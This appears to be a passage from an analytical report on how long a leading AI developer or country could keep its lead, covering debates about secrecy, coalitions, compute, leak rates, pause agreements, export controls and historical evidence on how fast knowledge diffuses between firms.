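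As for money, Kokotajlo noted that the AI laboratory DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. Christiano objected, as Hanson had, that hoarding means giving up revenue from sales. He added that in a very fast-growing economy, investors who could afford such a project one year might be poor by comparison a few years later. Kokotajlo answered that a government, unlike a company, could tax the whole AI boom and spend the revenue on a secret project, whose budget would then grow with the economy.

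### Coalitions of followers

Followers can also respond to a secretive leader by joining forces. Christiano predicted in Grace's post that even in wartime, when sharing technology risks helping an enemy, coalitions would keep pooling it until only a handful of factions were left. In the numerical example, if nobody has published anything for 24 months and two followers then share their secrets with each other, each will have 480 innovations against the leader's 264. If all nine followers share theirs, each will have 2,160.

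Kokotajlo replied that such coalitions would be harder to form than trade blocs or embargoes, because AI research depends heavily on a few gifted people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project, so one project could still gain a decisive advantage. That is true by definition, but it means the original leader might lose. If the coalition were broad enough, its victory would also not look much like domination by a single project.

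Christiano expected a coalition to resemble the ordinary world economy, in which companies pay to use one another's technology. He thought AI progress depended less on a few gifted people than on computing power, energy, data and other software, which firms can trade without bringing their researchers together.

Kokotajlo then shifted his argument to secrecy. A coalition beats the leader only if it can stop the leader from using its results, and the more members it has, the more likely one of them is to leak or sell them. In the example, if all nine followers share everything but the leader learns it too, only the leader is hoarding, and it is 264 innovations ahead. Christiano questioned why spying should work so much better for the leader than for the followers. If the leader has to buy access to their technology instead, it must sell something to pay for it.

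Kokotajlo has a point, because one organisation can keep a secret more easily than nine. But the leader's advantage in the example is small enough for a coalition of two to overcome, and two organisations may well be able to keep a secret. Kokotajlo also observed that the countries ranked second to tenth in power could unite against the strongest but usually do not. He expected AI projects to form two or three blocs of similar strength, which would set back the original leader and also make it harder for anyone to dominate.

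Kokotajlo and Christiano ended up closer to agreement than they started. In the review, Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. Christiano's doubts were about companies. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight the American government, since it might gain control of it through lobbying and activism backed by AI.

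Kokotajlo has since helped write "AI 2040", a policy plan under which the United States and China would be extremely open about their AI research to prevent a race, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. A leader that agreed to this would have to share the knowledge it had kept secret.

### Why a short lead might be enough

Kokotajlo argued that a lead of a few months could be enough to take over the world if progress was fast. He began with the advantage that a 30-year lead had given since the Industrial Revolution, which he expressed using the Elo system from chess. In that system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have had an advantage of at least 400 points over the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, steamships with iron hulls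 made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought Germany in 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910.

Kokotajlo reasoned that if progress became 10 times faster, three years would bring as much change as 30 did before, and if it became 100 times faster, about four months would be enough. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the discoveries made from 1925 to 2025 arrive within a decade. At that pace, a country with a one-year lead would be like one with the technology of 1945, including the atomic bomb, facing a rival with the technology of 1935.

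Kokotajlo also described a possible scenario in which the leading companies stop publishing and one of them gets a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks halve its lead to six months. He wrote that this would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his threshold of 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

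Readers also disputed the 30-year threshold. One objected that a German army sent back to 1910 would have run out of fuel, because Europe could not have supplied what it needed. The same reader pointed out that the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 ended in political defeat, even though modern forces faced weapons largely left over from a war that ended in 1989. Another noted that the 30 years applied to large countries, and that a company with one hundred-thousandth of the world's resources would have much further to grow before it could take over.

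A short lead also leaves followers less time to learn from what they steal. One commenter said that 30 years had been plenty of time to understand and copy stolen industrial secrets, but three years, let alone four months, might be too little to learn to use another project's code as skilfully as its developers do. Another replied that AI would probably speed up this learning too, for example by automating tests.

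The comparison with the Industrial Revolution also depends on everything speeding up together. If AI makes research ten times faster but factories and shipyards barely speed up, a country with a one-year lead could design weapons a decade ahead of its rivals' but still have only a year to build them.

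## The case that a lead rests on computing power and other things that cannot be copied

On the third view of diffusion, an AI leader can stay ahead because followers who learn its ideas may still lack the compute or other resources to use them. Similarly, a rival that steals the plans for a shipyard may still need years to build it.

### What an innovator needs besides the idea

The economist David Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, asked why companies that pioneer a technology often earn so little from it. One of his examples is the CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional images of the body. The British company EMI developed it and began selling it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use such a complex machine, and EMI could not provide them. General Electric and Technicare already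 sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could learn the scanner's essential features by taking one apart. Both had overtaken EMI by the end of the decade. In 1979 the EMI engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover.

EMI lacked complementary assets, Teece's term for the things besides the idea that a company needs to profit from an innovation. Some are generic, like the equipment in a running-shoe factory, and a company can easily buy or rent them. Others are specialised to one innovation, and a company that builds them loses most of what it spent on them if the innovation fails.

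On this account, imitators win when an innovation is easy to copy but hard to sell without specialised assets, and the imitators own those assets or can build them faster than the innovator. If law or secrecy protects the innovation well, the innovator has time to acquire the assets it lacks. If protection is weak and one company controls an asset that everybody needs, that company could take all the profit without inventing or copying anything. Imitators can also win early, by improving an immature design. De Havilland flew a jet airliner years before Boeing did, but it committed to a flawed design and could not switch when Boeing's became the standard.

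Compute only partly fits this scheme. A chip that can train one laboratory's model can usually train another's, so compute is closer to a generic asset than to the service network EMI lacked. It protects a leader only while rivals cannot get enough of it, whether because chips are scarce, money is short or a government forbids the sale. It also does not always favour the inventor. If a small laboratory finds a better way to train models, a company with ten times its compute may gain more from the method, much as General Electric gained from EMI's scanner.

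Teece (2018), in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, applied the framework to AI. Developers often release deep-learning software openly, so a company that uses it has to look for its advantage elsewhere. He named large quantities of good data and a distinctive product. He did not name compute, and observed that AI was getting cheaper as cloud providers rented it out. Training a leading model cost far less then than it does now.

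### How much of a model's performance comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of methods a developer keeps to itself. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They calculated each model's training compute from its number of parameters and the amount of text it learned from, and then fitted this equation:

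log-odds of a right answer = constant + *b* × log(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, corrected for guessing. The period term represents progress shared by everyone releasing models at about the same time. The developer term represents a company's lasting advantage over small developers, its "secret sauce". The remainder represents whatever is specific to one model.

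Ten times as much compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 percent. Shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 raised scores as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would. The large developers' advantages were equivalent to between 2.3 times as much compute, for DeepSeek, and about 61 times as much, for Microsoft and Nvidia.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the differences in performance. Developers' advantages and shared progress together explained 21 percent, most of it from developers' advantages. The other 47 percent was specific to individual models.

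Compute mattered much more at the frontier. The table shows what contributed to the rise in the best score between the first and last parts of the period, and to the fall in the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15 percent.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring at least 15 percent: from Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
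| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best score rose from 30 to 85 percent while training compute grew about 5,000-fold, and the extra compute was enough to explain the whole rise. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. Below the frontier, Nvidia's Minitron 4B slightly outscored Google's older Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and the developer's advantage and shared progress contributed about equally to that reduction. Secret methods therefore seem to help most in making small models with little compute.

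The frontier result depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not published. When the researchers left out models whose compute was estimated this way, the best remaining model was DeepSeek V3. Compute's contribution then fell from 2.9 to 1.5, still about twice the contribution of shared progress.

A larger problem with using these results to explain a lead is that the factors that move the frontier over time may differ from those that separate the leader from its nearest follower. Suppose two companies both increase their compute 5,000-fold, and one has secret methods that make its compute ten times as effective. Both owe most of their progress to compute, but the gap between them comes entirely from the secrets. The regression provides little evidence about whether real leaders have such an advantage. It estimates OpenAI's advantage over small developers at about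 tenfold, but the estimate is so uncertain that OpenAI may have no advantage at all.

DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.5, released about two months apart, allow a rough comparison of a follower with a leader. By the study's estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 60 times as much compute. DeepSeek V3 scored 73 percent. If compute were the only difference, GPT-4.5 should have scored about 92 percent, but it scored 85 percent. In log-odds, DeepSeek V3 was only about half as far behind as expected from the difference in compute, unless the compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is too high.

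The method also cannot separate the sources of a developer's advantage. Secret techniques, private data, skilled engineers and a stronger model to learn from are all combined in the same term, although some are much easier for a rival to obtain than others. If a secret technique makes very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, the regression counts the gain as an effect of compute. And if several companies start using the same technique, the gain counts as shared progress whether they read about it, stole it or each discovered it.

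The sample has limits too. About 770 of the entries derive from only 211 base models, so they are not all independent evidence. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering, because they had no data on that compute. Such models have since become standard at the frontier.

### How a lead in resources could grow

If compute sustains a lead, a leader that earns more from its AI can buy more compute and extend the lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines when this would happen. In a summary with the same title, Sytsma attributes the loss of Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors to diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. A decisive economic advantage would break this pattern, because the initial lead would keep reinforcing itself until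 the follower could do nothing to restore the balance.

The report models two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and their hardware. These gaps usually close on their own as the follower learns and invests. An intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research, could widen them, but the lead can also grow without one. In what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, wide use of the leader's AI yields experience that improves it, which leads to wider use. In the hardware moat, the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it use more AI, learn more from it and earn more.

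Each loop widens the lead only if it is stronger than the forces that close the gaps. For the flywheel, let β be the rate at which a gap in use adds to the gap in quality, and ρ the rate at which a gap in quality adds to the gap in use. The lead grows if β × ρ exceeds the product of the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves. If each gap would close at 20 percent a year, halving in about three and a half years, that product is 0.04, so the lead grows if, for example, β and ρ are both above 0.2.

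A shortage of chips holds the leader back at first, because only the leader has more AI than it can run. The shortage begins to protect the lead if the leader uses its income to add capacity faster than the follower can.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with randomly chosen values for most of the model's parameters. In about half of them the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's, and in about a fifth the two were converging. These shares depend heavily on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. For example, the rate at which a gap in quality grows or shrinks by itself was drawn with equal likelihood from anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50. A positive rate means an intelligence explosion, so five-eighths of the simulations should have included one by assumption.

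That left roughly 1,500 simulations without one. Only 82 of these reached the hundredfold gap, nearly all through the hardware moat. The model therefore gives some support to the idea that resources alone can make a lead permanent, but this rarely happens in it, at least under such a demanding definition. The upper limit of 0.50 also assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up from automated research after leaks and imitation. Nobody knows the right figure, and a much lower one would make runaway leads less common.

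### Why cheap models might catch up

Compute protects a leader only as long as having more of it makes a noticeable difference. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that eventually it won't. They call a model "meek" if its developer's budget stays fixed while the leader's grows exponentially.

Their argument uses a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's training compute *C* to its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

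loss = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^(−0.155)

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. As compute grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so each further increase lowers the loss by less.

Suppose two developers both start by spending $1,000 on a model, and one never spends more. Its models still improve, because every year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective. The leader benefits from the same progress and also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. The gap between their models' losses grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years it is below 0.09, even though the leader now spends about $340 million on a model. The timing is uncertain, because with an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the gap peaks only after about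 ten years.

Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence from real models. Models costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens (pieces of text) had come much closer to the best models on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. But when they held the number of parameters fixed instead of the price, the gap seemed constant or growing. They also doubted that their argument would hold for AI that learns from its own attempts at a task, because such AI is not limited to imitating human text.

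The argument that a lead in compute will not last depends on diffusion, because it assumes that every improvement in algorithms reaches developers with smaller budgets. If leaders keep their best methods secret, followers improve more slowly and the gap takes longer to close.

### Which measure of capability to use

Several of the same researchers later found that the result depends on how one measures capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a measure has an upper limit, the gap between a leader and a developer with a fixed budget eventually shrinks to zero, because both approach the same limit, though the leader gets there sooner. If a measure has no limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Many such measures grow faster than that.

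The same ability often has measures of both kinds:

| Ability | The gap eventually closes on | The gap does not close on |
|---|---|---|
| Answering test questions | Share of answers that are right | How many times over the error rate has fallen tenfold |
| Carrying out long tasks | Success rate on tasks of a fixed length | Length of task completed half the time |
| Playing a game with no ceiling on skill | Share of games won against a fixed opponent | Playing strength |

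A small difference in accuracy can matter a lot on long tasks. Suppose a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. One that gets 99.9 percent right has the same chance on a task ten times as long, 693 steps, even though it would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps.

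A lead measured in time can keep growing even while the follower's test scores converge with the leader's. At the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, a developer with a fixed budget moves along the leader's path at about 55 percent of the leader's speed. If the two start level, the follower is 1.8 years behind after four years and 4.5 years behind after ten. Most serious followers increase their budgets, so they would fall behind more slowly.

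Measures without an upper limit often seem more relevant to questions about domination. A contest can go to the side that is only slightly better, so a leader may keep winning even when the gap in performance is tiny. Compute also determines how many copies of a model a developer can run. If two companies have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, that company can do far more research. A follower may need much less to protect itself, however. If a certain level of capability is enough to deter an attack, the follower only has to reach that level before the leader acts.

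### Chip export controls

A government can try to create a lead in compute by denying chips to its rivals. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Sytsma points out in his summary that making models more efficient does not give a country the infrastructure to use them widely, so R1 was weaker evidence that the controls had failed than it first seemed. But China is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology at scale, so it could gain an economic advantage without the best models. He concludes that controls aimed at frontier models may be "necessary but not sufficient".

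Fogelson and colleagues expect the effect of controls to depend on the capability. Controls could maintain a lasting gap in abilities that have no useful upper limit. Where reaching a certain threshold is enough, such as being able to guide a novice through part of making a biological weapon, controls only delay the restricted country, provided it still benefits from some progress in hardware and algorithms.

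The RAND simulations also tested restrictions on compute that a follower uses to slow the leader. When the follower acted once the leader's income was five times its own, the strongest package of restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of cases with one. The result supports the view that hardware is a weak point for a leader whose advantage depends on it, but it does not show how well a leader's controls hold back a follower.

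### Evidence that would settle the question

If a lead rests on compute, a follower that obtains as much of it as the leader should soon catch up. A follower that had equal compute for several generations of models and still trailed would be strong evidence that the leader had something else, such as secret methods, better data or tacit knowledge. A single disappointing model would prove little, because Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range used compute about 41 times as effectively as those near the bottom.

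A follower that matched the leader with far less compute would count against this view, especially if it did so on long tasks and not just on tests where everyone scores close to 100 percent. But the follower could not have trained on the leader's answers, because it would then be benefiting from the leader's compute. Outsiders can rarely check either condition, because most leading companies don't publish how much compute they use or everything they train on. A change in export controls could provide a better test. If Chinese developers gained unrestricted access to the best chips and caught up within a generation or two, compute would have been the main thing holding them back.

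## How leakage and research speed together set the length of a lead

The three views differ on how fast the leader advances, how fast a follower would advance without help, and how quickly the leader's knowledge reaches that follower. Hanson and Christiano think knowledge spreads fast and the rest of the world's research nearly keeps up with the leader's. Bostrom and Kokotajlo expect a secretive leader to slow the leaks. Those who attribute a lead to compute doubt that a follower short of chips could use what leaks.

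### A simple equation for the gap

One equation connects these quantities. It is a simplification, since it treats capability as a single number and leakage as a steady flow. Let *G* be the gap between leader and follower, *g* the leader's progress each month, and *r* the progress the follower makes by its own research. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. The gap then changes at the rate

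d*G*/d*t* = *g* − *r* − δ*G*

When the gap is small, there is little to copy and the leader pulls away. Leakage grows as the gap widens, until it cancels the leader's advantage in research and the gap settles at (*g* − *r*)/δ. The calendar lag is the time the leader takes to cover that distance, (1 − *r*/*g*)/δ months.

Suppose the leader advances 1 unit a month, the follower advances 0.5 units a month by itself, and leakage closes 10 percent of the gap each month. The gap settles at 5 units, which is a lead of 5 months. If the leader halves the leakage rate, the gap eventually doubles to 10 units and the lead to 10 months, but it takes about 14 months to gain half of the extra lead.

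At a leak rate of 10 percent a month, a piece of knowledge stays secret for ten months on average. A follower that did no research at all would therefore trail by ten months, and on these assumptions no advantage in talent or compute could make the lag longer. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. With that advantage, the lag would be 8.9 months if research speed rose in proportion to compute, and 6.7 months if it rose with the square root of compute.

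That limit favours Hanson and Christiano, but it holds only if the follower can use everything that leaks. Suppose the follower can absorb at most 1 unit a month, because it lacks chips or no longer understands the leader's work. At first this cap makes no difference, since only half a unit leaks each month. But if the leader alone doubles its pace, the difference in research speed widens the gap by 1.5 units a month, while leaks narrow it by at most 1. The gap then grows by at least half a unit every month, without limit. Bostrom's cyclist who drops out of the slipstream is in this position, as is a follower who has the leader's methods but not its computing clusters.

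### What happens if the leader stops

If the leader stops, the follower draws level after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*r*) months

In the example, the follower takes about 6.9 months to catch up after the leader halts, although the calendar lag is only 5 months. Before the halt, the follower advanced 1 unit a month, half of it from leaks. As it approaches the leader, it has less left to copy, so its speed falls toward the half unit a month that comes from its own research.

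This result depends on leaks shrinking as the gap shrinks. If every secret instead leaked after exactly 10 months, leaks would continue at the old rate after the leader halted, and the follower would catch up in 5 months. Catching up would take less time than the calendar lag only if copying became easier once the leader stopped.

### What faster research does to a lead

Now suppose AI makes everyone's research ten times faster. The table shows where the gap and the lag settle under different assumptions about leaks. One unit is still a month of the leader's progress at the old speed.

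| Research | Share of the gap closed by leaks, per month | Gap in units | Calendar lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old speed | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten times faster, leaks unchanged | 0.1 | 50 | 5 |
| Ten times faster, leaks three times faster | 0.3 | 16.7 | 1.7 |
| Ten times faster, leaks ten times faster | 1.0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Ten times faster for the leader only, leaks unchanged | 0.1 | 95 | 9.5 |

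If research speeds up tenfold and the leak rate stays the same, the lead is still 5 months, but it now equals 50 months of progress at the old speed. If leaks also speed up tenfold, the lead shrinks to about two weeks, which equals 5 months of progress at the old speed, as before. Much of the dispute about frontrunners is therefore about whether leaks speed up along with research. Hanson assumed they would when he tied the first mover's advantage to a fixed share of a doubling time, while Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research.

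The table shows only the long-run values. If research becomes ten times faster overnight and the leak rate stays the same, the leader soon covers in days what used to take it months. The lag falls from 5 months to less than one within the first month, then climbs back towards 5, while the gap in capability widens throughout.

### A model in which research accelerates

A fuller version of the equation comes from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wants to know how long the United States and China could keep up an agreement to pause AI development. The answer depends partly on how fast a follower could catch a leader that had stopped. With Gan's main assumptions filled in, the follower's monthly progress is

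*a* × 2^(*t*/12) × 10^(*F*<sub>B</sub>) + δ × (*F* − *F*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *F* is the leader's capability and *F*<sub>B</sub> is the follower's. Both are measured on a scale from 0 (AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed *a*. That speed doubles every twelve months as compute grows, and also rises tenfold from 0 to 1 on the scale as better AI helps with the work. The second term is diffusion, which stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

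Gan sets the follower six months behind the leader and assumes it would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. They imply that diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and initially supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress.

The 81 percent figure depends on two judgements, the length of the lag and the catch-up time. In a simpler version of the model without acceleration, Gan finds that a lag of four months would imply a diffusion share of 94 percent, and a lag of eight months would imply 58 percent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured an average Chinese lag of seven months since 2023, which would put the share at about 70 percent. The catch-up time is harder to check, because no leader has stopped for long enough for anyone to measure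 it.

Followers with the same lag can differ greatly in how fast they would catch up. Gan compares several that all start six months behind:

| Follower | Months to catch a leader that stops |
|---|---|
| Gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion | 12.0 |
| Gets 41 percent from diffusion | 7.6 |
| Keeps pace entirely by its own research | 6.0 |
| Has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | 4.4 |

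A leader facing a follower that mostly copies can therefore pause for longer, or slow down a long way, without being overtaken. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at about an eighth of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. The leader stays in front even if it cuts the share of its compute used to improve capabilities from 50 percent to 0.9 percent, though its margin eventually shrinks almost to nothing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal.

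A pause gets riskier the longer it lasts, even if both sides keep to it. Compute keeps growing, so a follower that secretly restarts later has more of it. Gan's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year of joint pause and to 5.7 after two years, although the capability gap has not changed.

Tighter security helps less if it comes late. When Gan halves the diffusion rate at the moment the leader stops, catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter instead raises it to 13.5. In both cases, the gap has had no time to grow. In the simple example, halving leaks just before a halt lengthens catch-up from 6.9 months to 8.1, while halving them years earlier, so that the gap has already doubled by the halt, lengthens it to 13.9.

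Gan's model assumes that leaks do not speed up. Over an 18-month sprint from 0 to 1, the leader's pace rises about 28-fold while the diffusion rate stays at 10.6 percent a month. Gan's equations and numbers imply that the leader finishes about five months ahead, slightly less than at the start, but with a lead in capability that has grown about elevenfold. If the diffusion rate had risen as fast as research did, that lead would have grown far less.

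### Would leaks keep up with research?

There is no measurement of how AI changes the leak rate, and the answer probably differs from one route to another.

AI should speed up reverse engineering. A follower's AI agents could examine a rival's product, guess at the methods behind it and test hundreds of guesses at once. Hints would also become more useful, since a rumour that some approach works saves much more time if followers can test it in a week rather than a year. Followers can use the leader's own models for this work. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists such help among the things Chinese developers get from the United States, alongside distillation, espionage, returning staff, smuggled chips and purchased training environments.

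Their list also shows that the equation is too simple. Smuggled chips and rented American models raise a follower's own research speed. The chips keep doing so after the leader halts, and so do the models unless their owners cut off access. But the equation treats everything a follower gets from the leader as diffusion that ends when the leader stops.

Other routes depend on people, who don't speed up as research does. An engineer still takes months to decide to leave, negotiate with a new employer and start work there. As Bostrom argued, a company whose AI systems do the research can also grow without sharing its secrets with more people. And it may keep its best model for internal use, so that outsiders cannot query it in order to distil it. All this would keep the leak rate from rising, or even lower it, while research speeds up.

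A follower must also turn what it learns into a working system. Suppose it takes seven months to find out a secret and three more to train a model that uses it. If AI makes the first step ten times faster but training takes as long as before, the total falls from ten months to 3.7, which makes leaks only 2.7 times as fast overall.

Theft fits the equation least well because it closes the gap in jumps. Suppose that once every ten months, on average, a follower steals enough to draw level, and that it learns nothing in between. The gap still averages 5 units, but it exceeds 10 units about a seventh of the time and is below 1 unit nearly a fifth of the time. Whether the leader could exploit its lead would then depend heavily on when the last theft happened. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its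 best researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

Leaks will probably speed up, but by less than research does. Copying has more steps than research does that wait on people, hardware or an opportunity to steal, and the slowest step sets the pace. If so, the lead would shrink in months but grow in value, as in the row of the table where leaks become three times faster. A single well-timed theft could still eliminate the lead.

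### How much AI already speeds up one laboratory

The tenfold speed-up is hypothetical, but a smaller one may have begun. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR put the total pace of progress at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. From these findings, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is a factor of 1.74.

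This figure is for overall progress, which also depends on compute, so it implies a larger gain in researchers' productivity. It surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4 percent.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central result significant but gives reasons for caution. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other laboratories' models. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that smaller acceleration too, it makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and may not apply well to messier work. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because the leader tries not to leak the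 best evidence of how fast it is moving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on, and said it did so because the information could help other AI developers.

Earlier estimates of how much AI speeds up coding varied even more. In August the AI Futures Project cited a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, and an internal Anthropic survey in which staff put it at about 4 times. METR thought its own numbers were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. But it also distrusts surveys. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

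Faster coding doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same factor. One reader, discussing a post by Thomas Kwa, pointed out that if coding takes half of researchers' time and the other half is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double their output.

Even a modest speed-up could lengthen a lead if only the leader has it. In the simple example, a leader that becomes 1.7 times as fast while its follower stays the same ends up 7.1 months ahead instead of 5. With the more cautious factor of 1.3, the lead grows to 6.2 months. If the follower speeds up by the same factor, perhaps by using the leader's public models, the lead stays at 5 months. When only the leader speeds up, by a factor of 1.7, the lead first dips to about four and a half months and passes 5 again only after seven months.

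## How quickly knowledge escaped from firms, countries and secret programmes in the past

Nobody has measured how fast secrets pass between AI laboratories, but economists and historians have studied how fast other kinds of knowledge escaped. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries. The survey found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the innovation worked within about a year of its development.

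Knowledge escaped by different routes in different industries. In some, staff moved between firms, and engineers talked at conferences and through informal networks. In others, suppliers and customers passed on what they had seen, or rivals studied patent applications and took products apart. Some firms made little effort to keep secrets because they thought it would be futile. New processes tended to stay secret longer than new products, probably because a firm can run a process out of rivals' sight but has to sell a product.

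If secrets last 12 to 18 months on average, 6 to 8 percent of the gap in knowledge closes each month, somewhat slower than the 10.6 percent in Gan's model of the United States and China. But a rival that knows how a product works may still be unable to make it, and copying it takes more time and money. The lead in finished products would therefore have lasted longer than Mansfield's figures suggest.

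### What citations measure

Citations seem to show much slower diffusion. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, studied 2.4 million papers from 110 American universities and about 235,000 from 200 leading research firms, published between 1981 and 1999. They also examined 356,000 patents held by the same firms. They assumed that the chance of a later paper citing an earlier one depends on the number of years *L* between them:

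chance of citation = *A* × e^(−β₁*L*) × (1 − e^(−β₂*L*))

Here β₂ is how fast knowledge of the paper spreads, β₁ is how fast the paper goes out of date, and *A* is how often papers of that kind cite each other. Because β₂ was tiny, citations peak after about 1/β₁ years. For chemistry papers from universities, β₁ was 0.351, so the peak came after 2.85 years. The average citation comes about twice as late as the peak, because some papers attract citations for decades.

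Citations between firms peaked after 3.3 years for papers and 4.8 years for patents. The table compares these lags with how long institutions took to cite their own work.

| Years until citations peak | Citing the same institution | Citing another institution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| University papers | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Company papers | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Company patents | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 |

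Researchers can usually see their own company's work at once, yet citations to it still took 1.7 years to peak. They need that time to build on a result, write up what they find and get it through journal review, so about half of the 3.3 years has little to do with knowledge passing between firms. The remaining 1.6 years is close to the upper end of Mansfield's range.

Even that difference is mostly not due to secrecy. University researchers want others to read their work, yet universities still show a difference of 1.3 years, probably because colleagues can read a paper before publication and outsiders usually cannot. Adams and colleagues conclude that firms delay publication only slightly, but their data cannot include results that a firm never publishes, which are the ones a frontrunner would most want to protect.

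Mansfield's survey measured the time from a decision or a finished innovation until a rival knew about it. A citation lag starts later, when a journal publishes a paper or the patent office grants a patent, and by then other firms may already know about the work. It also ends later, when somebody publishes work that cites the original.

Patent citations are harder to interpret because examiners and lawyers choose many of them, so the inventor may never have seen the earlier patent. Patents also take about two years to be granted after application. The longer lag for patents may therefore reflect this delay, or inventors may rely on older knowledge than scientists do.

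Among universities, citations peaked soonest in physics, after 1.75 years, and latest in computer science, after 4.25 years. The slow journals of the time explain much of this gap, which nearly disappeared when researchers cited colleagues at their own university. AI researchers now often post papers online as soon as they are written, so the old figure for computer science is a poor guide to AI. A more useful finding is that the same science took about twice as long to reach the slowest industry as the fastest, and tended to arrive sooner where firms did a lot of research themselves.

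### Why engineers help their rivals

Some of what Mansfield described as leakage may have been trade. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) reports interviews with managers at eleven American steel companies, nearly all of them minimills, which melt scrap instead of smelting ore. Engineers at ten of the companies routinely gave unpublished know-how to other firms, sometimes to direct competitors. Some companies trained a competitor's workers free of charge or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. They expected help of similar value in return, and top managers knew about the exchanges and approved.

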